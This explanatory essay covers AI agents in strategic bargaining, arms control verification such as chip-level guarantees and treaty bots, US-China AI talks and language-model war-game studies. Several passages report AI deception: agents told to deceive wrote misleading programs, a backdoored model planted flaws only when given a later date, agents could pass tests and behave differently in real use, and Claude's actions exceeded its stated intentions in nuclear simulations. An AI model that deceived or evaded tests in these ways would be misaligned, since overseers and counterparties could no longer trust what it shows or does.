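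If neither side can see what the other has done, pressing is the better choice only when the chance that the other side presses is below 2 in 13, or about 15%, with these payoffs. If both sides press with exactly that probability, neither gains by changing its own probability, and they clash about 2.4% of the time. A side that wrongly thinks it is well ahead in the race will underestimate the chance that the other side presses, and will press when it shouldn't.

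A player can be worse off for being able to read the other side's program. Suppose B's agent reads A's code and then picks the best response. A can submit a program that presses no matter what B does, and B's agent will hold back and get 1. If A knew that B's agent couldn't read the code, A would gain nothing from writing it that way. As in the inspection example, the new ability harms B because A knows about it. B might therefore do better by refusing to look, or by committing before there is anything to read.

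The weakest step is the claim that agents will give in no matter how the demand came about. People in the ultimatum game often reject unfair splits at a cost to themselves, and an AI agent could have a similar policy. For example, it could respond to a demand for 5 by holding back 86% of the time and pressing the other 14%. The side making the demand would then average 0.86 × 5 − 0.14 × 10 = 2.9, less than the 3 it could get by sharing, so it would have no reason to make the demand.

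This policy removes the incentive to race if both sides agree on what a fair share is. If each believes the whole sea lane belongs to it, each will treat the other's claim as extortion and resist it. The other side also has to see the policy before it commits, which again rewards moving early. A waiting period before commitments become binding would let both sides notice a clash, but each might then wait for the other to withdraw.

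The commitment race is so far theoretical, and nobody has documented one between AI agents. Kokotajlo called his own claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

### Making a clash less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require the two sides to agree on who should get what. It changes a game so that every player does at least as well as it would have in the original, however the original would have turned out.

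Most changes don't meet this standard. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can have Alice and Bob play either Chicken or a game that pays each $5. Which game is better for them depends on how they would have played Chicken, which the theory doesn't determine.

Suppose both states in the sea-lane dispute let AI agents play for them and agree that if both agents press, the ships stay in port and each state pays a penalty worth 1. They also instruct their agents to choose exactly as if a clash still meant a loss of 10 for each state. If the agents would have clashed 10% of the time, each state gains 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average. The gain is the same whether A or B usually wins in the other 90% of cases, so a state that expects to do well in the original game has no reason to object.

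The agents must not press more often just because a clash now does less harm. If they choose according to the real penalty of 1, pressing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other side presses is below 50%, up from about 15%. Clashes then happen 25% of the time, and each side's average payoff falls from 2.69 to 2, so the milder penalty leaves both states worse off. If the agents behave as before, the average instead rises to about 2.91.

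*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the underlying assumption that players will play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure once any move that is always worse than another is dropped. This is plausible for software that follows the instruction to treat the penalty as 10, but less so for people, who know how bad a clash would really be for them.

Each state also has to check that the other has given its agent the same instruction. If only A's agent treats a clash as a loss of 10, B's agent can press more often and A's agent will give way. Finally, the two states need a milder substitute for the clash that both will accept once it happens.

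*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the idea into the programs. Each side writes the program it would have used anyway and adds a "renegotiation" clause. If the original programs would clash and both contain the clause, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. Otherwise the clause does nothing, so the sides can add it without first settling their dispute. But a side that counts on the clause may write a tougher original program, which is the same problem as agents growing bolder.

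### What language models do with each other's programs

People used to write the programs for these games themselves, and the programs had to be simple enough to analyse by hand. Language models can now both write and read them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using the models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, instead of relying on proofs.

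Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better.

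Accuracy of 84% would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a simple case. Suppose player 2's program cooperates if a model judges player 1's program to be cooperative, and the model is right with probability a in either case. Player 1 gets 3a on average from a program that cooperates and 5 − 4a from one that defects, so cooperating is better if a is above five sevenths, or about 71%. But the 239 strategies weren't written to fool a reader. If player 1 could write a defecting program that the model judged cooperative more than 38% of the time, up from 16%, defecting would again be better.

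Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2, a freely available Chinese model, write programs to play against one another. In each of ten rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers took over.

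These results are weaker evidence about conditional commitments than they seem, because each program played ten rounds of the base game, and tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The agents' programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player sees the other's strategy, then either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with anyone who would share with you. Always taking came last, and always sharing came second to last.

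The ranking depends on which strategies entered and how they were scored. Eight of the nine strategies would share with at least one opponent, and Glass's scoring made the gain from receiving a share about five times the loss from giving one. When two copies of the winning strategy met, sharing and taking were both consistent with the text, and the model chose sharing. Language models also introduce a new kind of error. A failed proof search finds no proof, whereas a language model may misread a cooperative strategy as hostile.

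### Whether the program shown is the one that acts

All of this assumes that each side can know what program the other will actually use. Suppose A can display a cooperative program and secretly run one that defects. B notices the swap before play with probability d, and defects if it does. A then gets 5 − 4d on average from the swap, which is less than the 3 from honest cooperation only if d is above one half.

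Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides defect, however much else they know about each other, because neither can see the features that determine the other's behaviour.

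They also simulated programs that had only partial information about their opponents. Each program assigned probabilities to which of eight programs it was facing, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. When the programs required 80% confidence, cooperation was impossible with 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent removed, but every simulated population reached it at 48%. When they required only 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. When they required certainty, they needed complete information. The exact thresholds are specific to this set of eight programs, but the pattern suggests that cautious rivals need much more information about each other than trusting ones do.

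Proofs that a given model produced a given answer could make some swaps detectable, but they don't stop the owner from ignoring the answer, switching the agent off or sending a second agent that nobody has inspected. An agent commits its owner only if nothing else can act in its place. The same problem arises with the robots, whose displayed programs may not control their buttons.

A further difficulty is that no one can tell what a neural network will do by reading it. The code that runs a language model is short and reveals little about the model's behaviour, which depends on billions of weights that no one can read like a program. The models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but planted flaws when it gave 2024, would have looked harmless to anyone who tested them only with the earlier date. No one can prove mathematically how networks this large will behave.

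Simulating an agent doesn't require understanding its weights, but the simulated agent has to behave as it would in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues note that if B tests A's program on a fixed set of situations, A can change the program's behaviour in every other situation without B noticing. Testing deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from the real encounter. An agent that acts in the world also draws on its memory, messages from its owner and what it finds online, so B would have to reproduce all of these to predict its choice.

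Showing the weights also has drawbacks. A rival that can run A's model has effectively stolen it, and can take its time searching for inputs that make the model concede. Oesterheld told Filan that companies keep their trading programs' code secret for a similar reason, since one trader's gain is mostly another's loss.

The idea is therefore most practical for short programs that people can read in full. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents worked this way, since a language model wrote each program but the program made the moves. Two rivals could each let such a program set their monthly limit on computing power according to what the other side's program does. Each side could check every line of the other's program, but would still need to trust the measurements fed into it and make sure the machines stayed within the limit.

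## Agreements between states enforced by machines

A limit on computing power, like any agreement between states, needs something to make both sides comply. Some agreements enforce themselves because neither side gains by leaving while the other stays. Rival navies, for example, follow common rules for passing at sea because a collision would hurt both. In a verified agreement, such as the Cold War missile treaties, each side might like to cheat in secret but expects the other to notice and respond. In a machine-enforced agreement, a machine carries out the terms or blocks a breach. Neither government can override it once it is running, so the agreement doesn't depend on anyone's decision to keep it.

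AI may help negotiators find self-enforcing agreements, but otherwise adds little to them. It could make verified agreements possible where secrecy now prevents them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could share their governments' secrets with each other, report only the deal they reach, and forget the rest. Similarly, in the inspection example, B could let an AI inspector into its data centre and allow it to send out a single word, "compliant" or "not". B would still have to check that the inspector couldn't send anything else, and A would have to check that B hadn't tampered with it.

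Machine-enforced agreements between states would be almost entirely new. Smart contracts control only digital assets, and no existing machine could interpret a treaty, judge a disputed incident and direct an army.

### What an agreement on AI would have to observe

Suppose two states agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each then has to watch the other's chips, electricity use, training runs and uses of finished models, which get harder to observe in roughly that order.

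Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so inspectors can count them there. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. With cooling, 100,000 advanced chips draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see the substations and cooling equipment. But a state that cheats can use fewer chips for longer. In principle, 25,000 chips running for a year do the same work as 100,000 running for three months, and they draw only 35 megawatts. Inspectors also can't tell from electricity use whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so they would have to look inside the computers.

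In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) distinguish two claims that a rival would want to check. The first is that the AI systems the rival knows about lack some dangerous ability or would refuse to use it. The second is that no unknown systems exist. Checking the second might require tracking most of a country's computing power, which few governments would welcome.

Verification also has to be fast. Suppose a secret project would give state A a decisive strategic advantage after 12 months, and state B needs eight months to respond. B has to detect the project within the first four months. If B's monitoring has a 30% chance of catching the project each month, B misses that deadline 24% of the time. With a 50% monthly chance, B misses it 6% of the time.

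### Guarantees built into the chips

The chips themselves could do part of the monitoring. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series for the British research agency ARIA, examine how states could use flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. These are additions to an AI chip that let its owner prove what the chip has done, or restrict what it will do. They would work like this:

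1. The manufacturer adds a small "guarantee processor" to the AI chip and seals both inside a secure enclosure.
2. The states agree on rules and load them onto the guarantee processor.
3. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and signs statements about its work. The other side can check the signature without seeing the model or the data.
4. Under a stricter agreement, the guarantee processor also blocks work that breaks the rules. It can require an operating licence and stop the chip when the licence lapses.
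5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

Chips that only report what they do would support a verified agreement. Chips that also block forbidden work would enforce the agreement themselves.

Aarne and Petrie discuss uses for chips that enforce agreements, ranging from keeping powerful chips away from criminals to checking military AI in sensitive facilities. States could also confirm that each other's laboratories follow agreed safety rules. The most ambitious use is to preserve a balance of power by using the chips to hold back a country that would otherwise get far ahead.

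None of this is ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate by FlexHEG's designers that the technology might take "several years" to develop. Some commercial chips have related security features, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would withstand a determined government, because chipmakers hurry to release products and customers can't easily judge security. States would also have to register the many AI chips that lack the new parts, though they could probably exempt ordinary graphics cards.

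The cost is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie use overheads of 5% and 10% as illustrations, not estimates. On a chip that sells for $30,000, a 10% overhead would add $3,000, or $3 billion for a million chips. A great power could afford that if the chips prevent a war, but a company has little reason to pay it voluntarily.

#### Whether a rival could trust the design

A country won't rely on a guarantee processor if its rival might have hidden a way around the rules. This fear is plausible, since people have long suspected the American National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a flaw harder to hide. But this takes time, and physical defences are harder to check than software because nobody can prove mathematically that an enclosure will resist every drill and chemical.

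Two blocs that don't trust each other could instead each supply a guarantee processor for every chip. The chip would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly permit what the agreement forbids. However, either bloc might be able to stop the other's chips in a crisis by making its own processor disagree on purpose. Both blocs would also still need to trust the enclosure protecting the part that checks whether the processors agree.

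#### Whether inspectors would catch a bad chip

Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. The chance that they test at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>.

| Compromised chips | Chance of sampling at least one | What a cheat might do with them |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1% | Copy a powerful model out of the protected system |
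| **100** | 10% | Run or modify a model against the rules |
| **1,000** | 63% | Do the same on a larger scale |
| **10,000** | Over 99.9% | Train a forbidden model |

These figures assume that the tests always recognise a compromised chip. Even if they do, sampling is far better at catching a secret training programme than at preventing the theft of one model, because a thief might need to defeat only a single device and could then run the model on chips outside the agreement. The proposal's other protections include cameras and staff from each bloc in the factories, and random allocation of chips so that a buyer can't arrange to receive a compromised batch. Intelligence agencies would look for secret factories and data centres, much as they look for secret nuclear programmes today.

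### Armies bound by a treaty

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine machines that enforce agreements about much more than computing. In one of their two designs, two countries verifiably constrain their own automated militaries to obey a treaty. They give the idea only a sentence and don't say who would build the machines, who would check them or what would happen if circumstances changed.

Each country would presumably build its own robots, since few armies would buy weapons from a rival. The rival would have to inspect the robots' software, and what it learned could help it defeat them in a war. It would also need to inspect them repeatedly or seal them against tampering, because otherwise the owner could install new software as soon as the inspectors left.

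Patell and Guest analyse a similar idea, the active shield, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. It is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest point out that restricting some weapons does little good if the owner has enough unrestricted ones. In the commitment problem from the start, A promised B 35 and kept 65, but its 90% chance of winning made war worth 80 to it. A will still break its promise if its unrestricted forces alone would give it more than a 75% chance of winning at the same cost, because war would then be worth more than 65 to it. A will keep its promise if those forces give it a lower chance than that.

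The machine also has to be able to apply the rule. To obey "never strike first", a weapon has to determine who started the war. Its owner could fool it by faking an enemy attack, and the enemy could fool it by hiding a real one. Each side would also push for a definition of "attack" that it privately knew how to get around. A rule against crossing a certain line is easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that shuts itself down on entering a rival's airspace. But this rule would also prevent the missile from retaliating, which "never strike first" would allow, so the missile could no longer deter that rival.

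A location rule can also fail when a third country, C, gets involved. If C moved its forces behind the line and attacked A from there, A's robots couldn't follow them. A would want an exception, but B would worry that A might use it as a pretext.

### A treaty bot

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's other design, a third-party "treaty bot" enforces an agreement between two countries. They could build it together or ask a neutral country to build it. Either way, both would have to check it for hidden flaws, as they would with the guarantee processors. The bot would also need some power over the two countries, because without it the bot could only monitor them and report violations.

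Suppose the bot commands an army that fights for whichever country is the victim. In the same example, the army would have to cut A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.75 to keep A to its promise. If A kept getting stronger, the army would have to keep growing. An army that powerful would endanger both countries if someone took control of it. B would also have a reason to provoke A, or fake an attack by A, to bring the bot into a war on B's side.

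It seems more practical to give the bot control over chips. If every large data centre needed a current licence to run its chips, the bot could punish a breach by letting the offender's licences lapse. It wouldn't need an army, and it could start by shutting down a small share of the chips and restore them if the breach ended. This would deter only a country that still relied on those chips. A country that had already used its AI to design and build new weapons could keep them even if it lost its data centres. A mistaken shutdown could also cut off hospitals and banks in a country that had done nothing wrong.

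Both designs have problems when the treaty's text doesn't fit the facts. Governments often settle such cases by negotiating or by ignoring a minor breach. A bot could be more consistent, but it would need instructions about when to ignore a breach, and each country would test the limits of those instructions.

### Automatic retaliation

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI could let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it. The country could do this without the other side's agreement. The commitment would make an otherwise empty threat believable, because a machine can carry out the threat even if retaliation no longer serves any purpose.

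The nearest precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system. By most published accounts, it entered service in the mid-1980s and worked only after leaders had switched it on in a crisis. It monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and couldn't reach the command, a small group of officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic version but appear to have kept the officers.

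The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system couldn't do much to deter the United States. It may have done more to calm Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew retaliation would follow anyway. Rendall and colleagues expect automated nuclear decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

The main danger is a false alarm. Suppose automatic retaliation lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1% to 0.2%. It then makes nuclear war less likely only if the machine's yearly chance of launching by mistake is below 0.8%. A machine with a 0.5% chance would meet that condition, but would still have about a 10% chance of starting a war by mistake within 20 years. Nobody could measure such a low rate beforehand, because an error that happens once in 200 years on average is unlikely to appear in testing.

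An enemy or a third country might also trigger the machine deliberately. Patell and Guest compare this with fooling an active shield. An attacker has to hide a signal to keep a shield locked, which it can often do by jamming, but someone who wants to set off an automatic punishment has to create a false signal. That may be harder when the machine accepts only authenticated messages, but easier when it relies on physical sensors such as radar or seismometers.

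### How the stronger side could show restraint

A country that is ahead in AI could try to reassure its rivals before they decide to attack or sabotage its projects. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. They want the United States to show that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival even if AI let it do so easily. They argue that this is in the United States' own interest, because a war with a near-equal rival would be terrible for it even if it won.

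The formal model has a leader, A, that is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. B decides whether to start a preventive war before A gains its advantage. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive A would gain 100 by using its advantage to crush B. A could give up 10 to make a gesture of goodwill, such as scrapping some weapons. A restrained A would give up 10 to avoid losing 20. An aggressive A would be even more willing to do so, since avoiding war also lets it gain 100 later, so B can't infer from the gesture that A is restrained.

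A penalty that A suffers only if it attacks B works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A gains nothing by attacking, so B can safely wait without knowing which type it faces. But it is hard to find a penalty that still matters to a country with a decisive advantage. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries may no longer be able to punish the United States. A penalty that is large today could also be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. And the leaders who made the promise may leave office, or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

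#### Measures that might help

Patell and Guest think several modest measures may together reassure rivals, even though none would be enough alone. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes. It could also tighten its control over the use of force, though the wording matters. A 2014 bill would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week, so it might not have applied to an AI-run first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

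They consider escrow, a deposit held by a third party, one of the more promising of the stronger measures. The United States could deposit AI chips instead of money, placing a large number in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Ordinary deposits have a weakness, which is that the owner eventually wants them back, but the United States could leave the chips abroad indefinitely and still benefit from them. It could try to recapture them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

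Restraint measures work best when the rival isn't sure that it is in danger. Suppose the rival, B, would lose 100 if A crushed it and 20 in a preventive war that removed the danger. B then attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 20%. It sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A would get one if it is, and a 60% chance that A would then use it to crush B. Multiplying these gives a 29% chance of being crushed, so B attacks. If restraint measures lower the last estimate to 40%, the total falls to just under 20% and B waits.

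The measures could also backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons might convince B that such weapons are coming. If the rules raised B's first two estimates to 80% each, the combined estimate would be about 26% even with the last at 40%, and B would attack after all.

#### Why the hardest case stays hard

If B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage, restraint measures have to bring B's last estimate below 20% on their own. If B is also nearly certain that A wants to crush it, almost nothing will be enough except making an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call measures that do this foreclosure guarantees. For example, A might build AI that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help use them.

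No developer can yet make a model reliably refuse to design weapons. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply undo its training, so A would have to show that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might help build a successor that didn't refuse, or make a discovery in physics that engineers could turn into a weapon. Blocking all such research would lose much of the AI's value. Patell and Guest think a credible promise may still be possible in this case, but only with a large political effort and technical breakthroughs.

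A government's promise may not be enough. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Rivals that think this way will want the agreement to cover companies' AI too.

### When the bargain turns out to be bad

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that machine-enforced agreements could persist even if both sides came to regret them. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models is a likely example. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. After three years, a fixed limit would therefore allow models that would have needed about 27 times as much computing power when the states signed. A limit strict enough to account for this might block useful and harmless models in the meantime.

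#### Expiry dates

The states could limit the damage from a mistake by giving the agreement an expiry date, but an agreement short enough to do that may not prevent the war, because the weaker side also considers what it will get afterwards. Suppose the amounts in A's promise to B are yearly incomes. B gets 35 a year under the agreement and 20 a year once it expires, or 30 a year if it fights now. If B values each year's income at 90% of the year before, the agreement has to last at least 11 years for B to prefer it to war. If B is more patient and the figure is 97%, it has to last at least 37 years.

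Patell and Guest see the same problem in an escrow that returns the deposit on a fixed date, because an aggressive country could wait for its money and then attack. A limited period is more useful if the weaker side expects to catch up or negotiate a better arrangement before the period ends.

#### Amendment by joint consent

If the two governments can change the terms by mutual consent, they avoid the worst outcome, in which both want to leave and neither can. This doesn't help when only one side regrets the agreement, because the other can refuse. It also creates a risk for the weaker state, B. If the stronger state, A, can't break the agreement by force, it can use sanctions, cyber attacks or covert influence to make B's government consent to a change. B therefore has to consider whether its future leaders could withstand that pressure. A waiting period and a vote in B's parliament would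 make consent harder to force, but would also slow down fixes that both sides want.

Aarne and Petrie's scheme combines the two approaches. States could update the rules on the chips, but only with a consensus of approvers, to protect against abuse. Each update would expire unless renewed, and the chips would then revert to a baseline set of rules. This makes the baseline very important in negotiations. If one state could live with it much more easily than the other, that state could block every renewal until the other made concessions.

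#### An emergency override

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an automatic penalty. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so the sanctions returned in law but were not enforced everywhere.

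A machine could close that gap by imposing the penalty itself. Patell and Guest are unsure whether anyone should be able to stop the penalty, as a Security Council vote could have. If an override exists, a country that has gained a decisive advantage might force others to use it, but without one a false alarm could cause a disaster. An override is easier to justify for a penalty that does its damage quickly, such as destroying a data centre, than for one that builds up over months and leaves time to correct an error.

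### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI but are far from any agreement that machines could check or enforce. In September 2026, after President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, instead of "AI".

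Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the talks. He said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a useful first step, since two countries can't verify a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure them. The governments had promised a session of the dialogue by November, but it is unclear whether a formal one took place.

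Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

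The new understanding lacks detail. It appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Centrum.cz article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

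Trump's position on regulating AI is unclear. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both he and Xi want regulations. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The understanding may partly enforce itself, because neither government wants its own software to start a war. It is weakest where faster decisions win battles, because each side would gain by automating and the other couldn't easily tell. To an outsider, an officer who weighs a decision looks much like one who approves whatever the computer recommends. Taken literally, the understanding would also rule out fully automatic retaliation and an AI that enforces a treaty with its own army. It would still allow software that stops weapons from firing or chips from running.

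## What players and AI models do in simulated crises

A move affects behaviour only if someone might choose it. Little in history shows how governments would act in a race for powerful AI, so researchers put people, and now AI models, into simulated crises and record what they do.

These exercises are called war games even when they involve no fighting. A war game can show which moves occur to informed players, how opponents respond, and where a sensible-looking plan fails, but not how likely a move is in reality. If players steal secrets in nine games out of ten, a real government won't necessarily do so 90% of the time, because all the games share the same rules and draw on similar players. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds that players need plausible constraints and meaningful choices, and that a game's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement goes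 into it.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

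Each turn covers two years, and all teams decide at the same time. A team divides its research effort among technologies on a preset chart and takes up to two policy actions, which it can invent and keep secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome based on the teams' scores for military, cyber and soft power, and often a dice roll.

Games outside conferences usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. The games are therefore better evidence of how people who think about AI expect governments to act than of how governments would act.

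Cyber operations were widespread, especially for espionage, and the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in a game, one side often led in research and the other in cyber power, so a single theft could change who was ahead. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, as the theory of preventive war predicts. The few agreements to slow development or pursue it jointly often failed because somebody secretly broke them. The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

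The designers influenced these results by choosing what to show the players. Every team has a cyber power score, and the research chart includes an autonomous cyber weapon, so hacking is an obvious move. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it will comply or defect, which suggests cheating to players who hadn't thought of it.

The outcome of an improvised move depends on the facilitator's view of the world. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, it may have to pass an extra test that represents opposition in Congress or the courts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that nationalisation is easier for China, but this finding partly reflects the facilitators' assumptions.

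No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety worries, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. But teams often reached this decision on the final turn, when waiting could gain them little.

Much of the evidence also comes from memory. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the three facilitators who supplied the findings had helped design the game and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this.

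### Language models in command

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five models from 2023. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Each model ran through ten simulations in each of three scenarios.

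No model reduced tensions to a statistically significant degree in any scenario, including one that began without a conflict. All of them built up their forces, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. All these models are now long out of date.

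#### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

The menu had 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action, and a side's action didn't have to match its declared intention. At nuclear levels, the simulation sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

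| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | Never | Twice, through accidents | Once, by choice |
| **Actions that matched the declared intention** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Actions more aggressive than declared** | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
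| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Concessions** | None | None | None |

The first row overstates the use of nuclear weapons because two of the options ranked above a tactical strike are threats, such as targeting a rival's cities and demanding surrender. Payne also explains GPT-5.2's two all-out wars inconsistently, attributing both to accidents in the main text but to the model's choices in some footnotes.

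Threats rarely worked. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which is arguably a withdrawal for an attacker. They did this 45 times, in about 7% of their choices.

Claude usually kept its word at low levels of conflict, but went further than it had declared in 60 to 70% of its more serious actions. Payne treats this as deliberate deception. But according to an appendix to the paper, each side saw the other's declaration only after both had acted. If so, a false declaration couldn't mislead an opponent about the current turn, though it could still affect the model's reputation.

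GPT-5.2's behavior differed more than any other model's between games with and without a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently in another. Payne can't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines, because the scenarios that had them also described more desperate situations.

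Some differences between models seem to carry over to other games. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 choices in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when others took advantage of them.

#### Single questions instead of games

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put about 380,000 questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2. Each question stood alone and no opponent responded, so this was not a game. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

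The share of answers in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers. In separate scenarios about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, the models almost always advised against it. But GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of their answers.

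These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because he counted games rather than choices. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its choices, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponent, the scoring and the pressure of a losing position.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model gives consistently.

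### How far to trust the simulations

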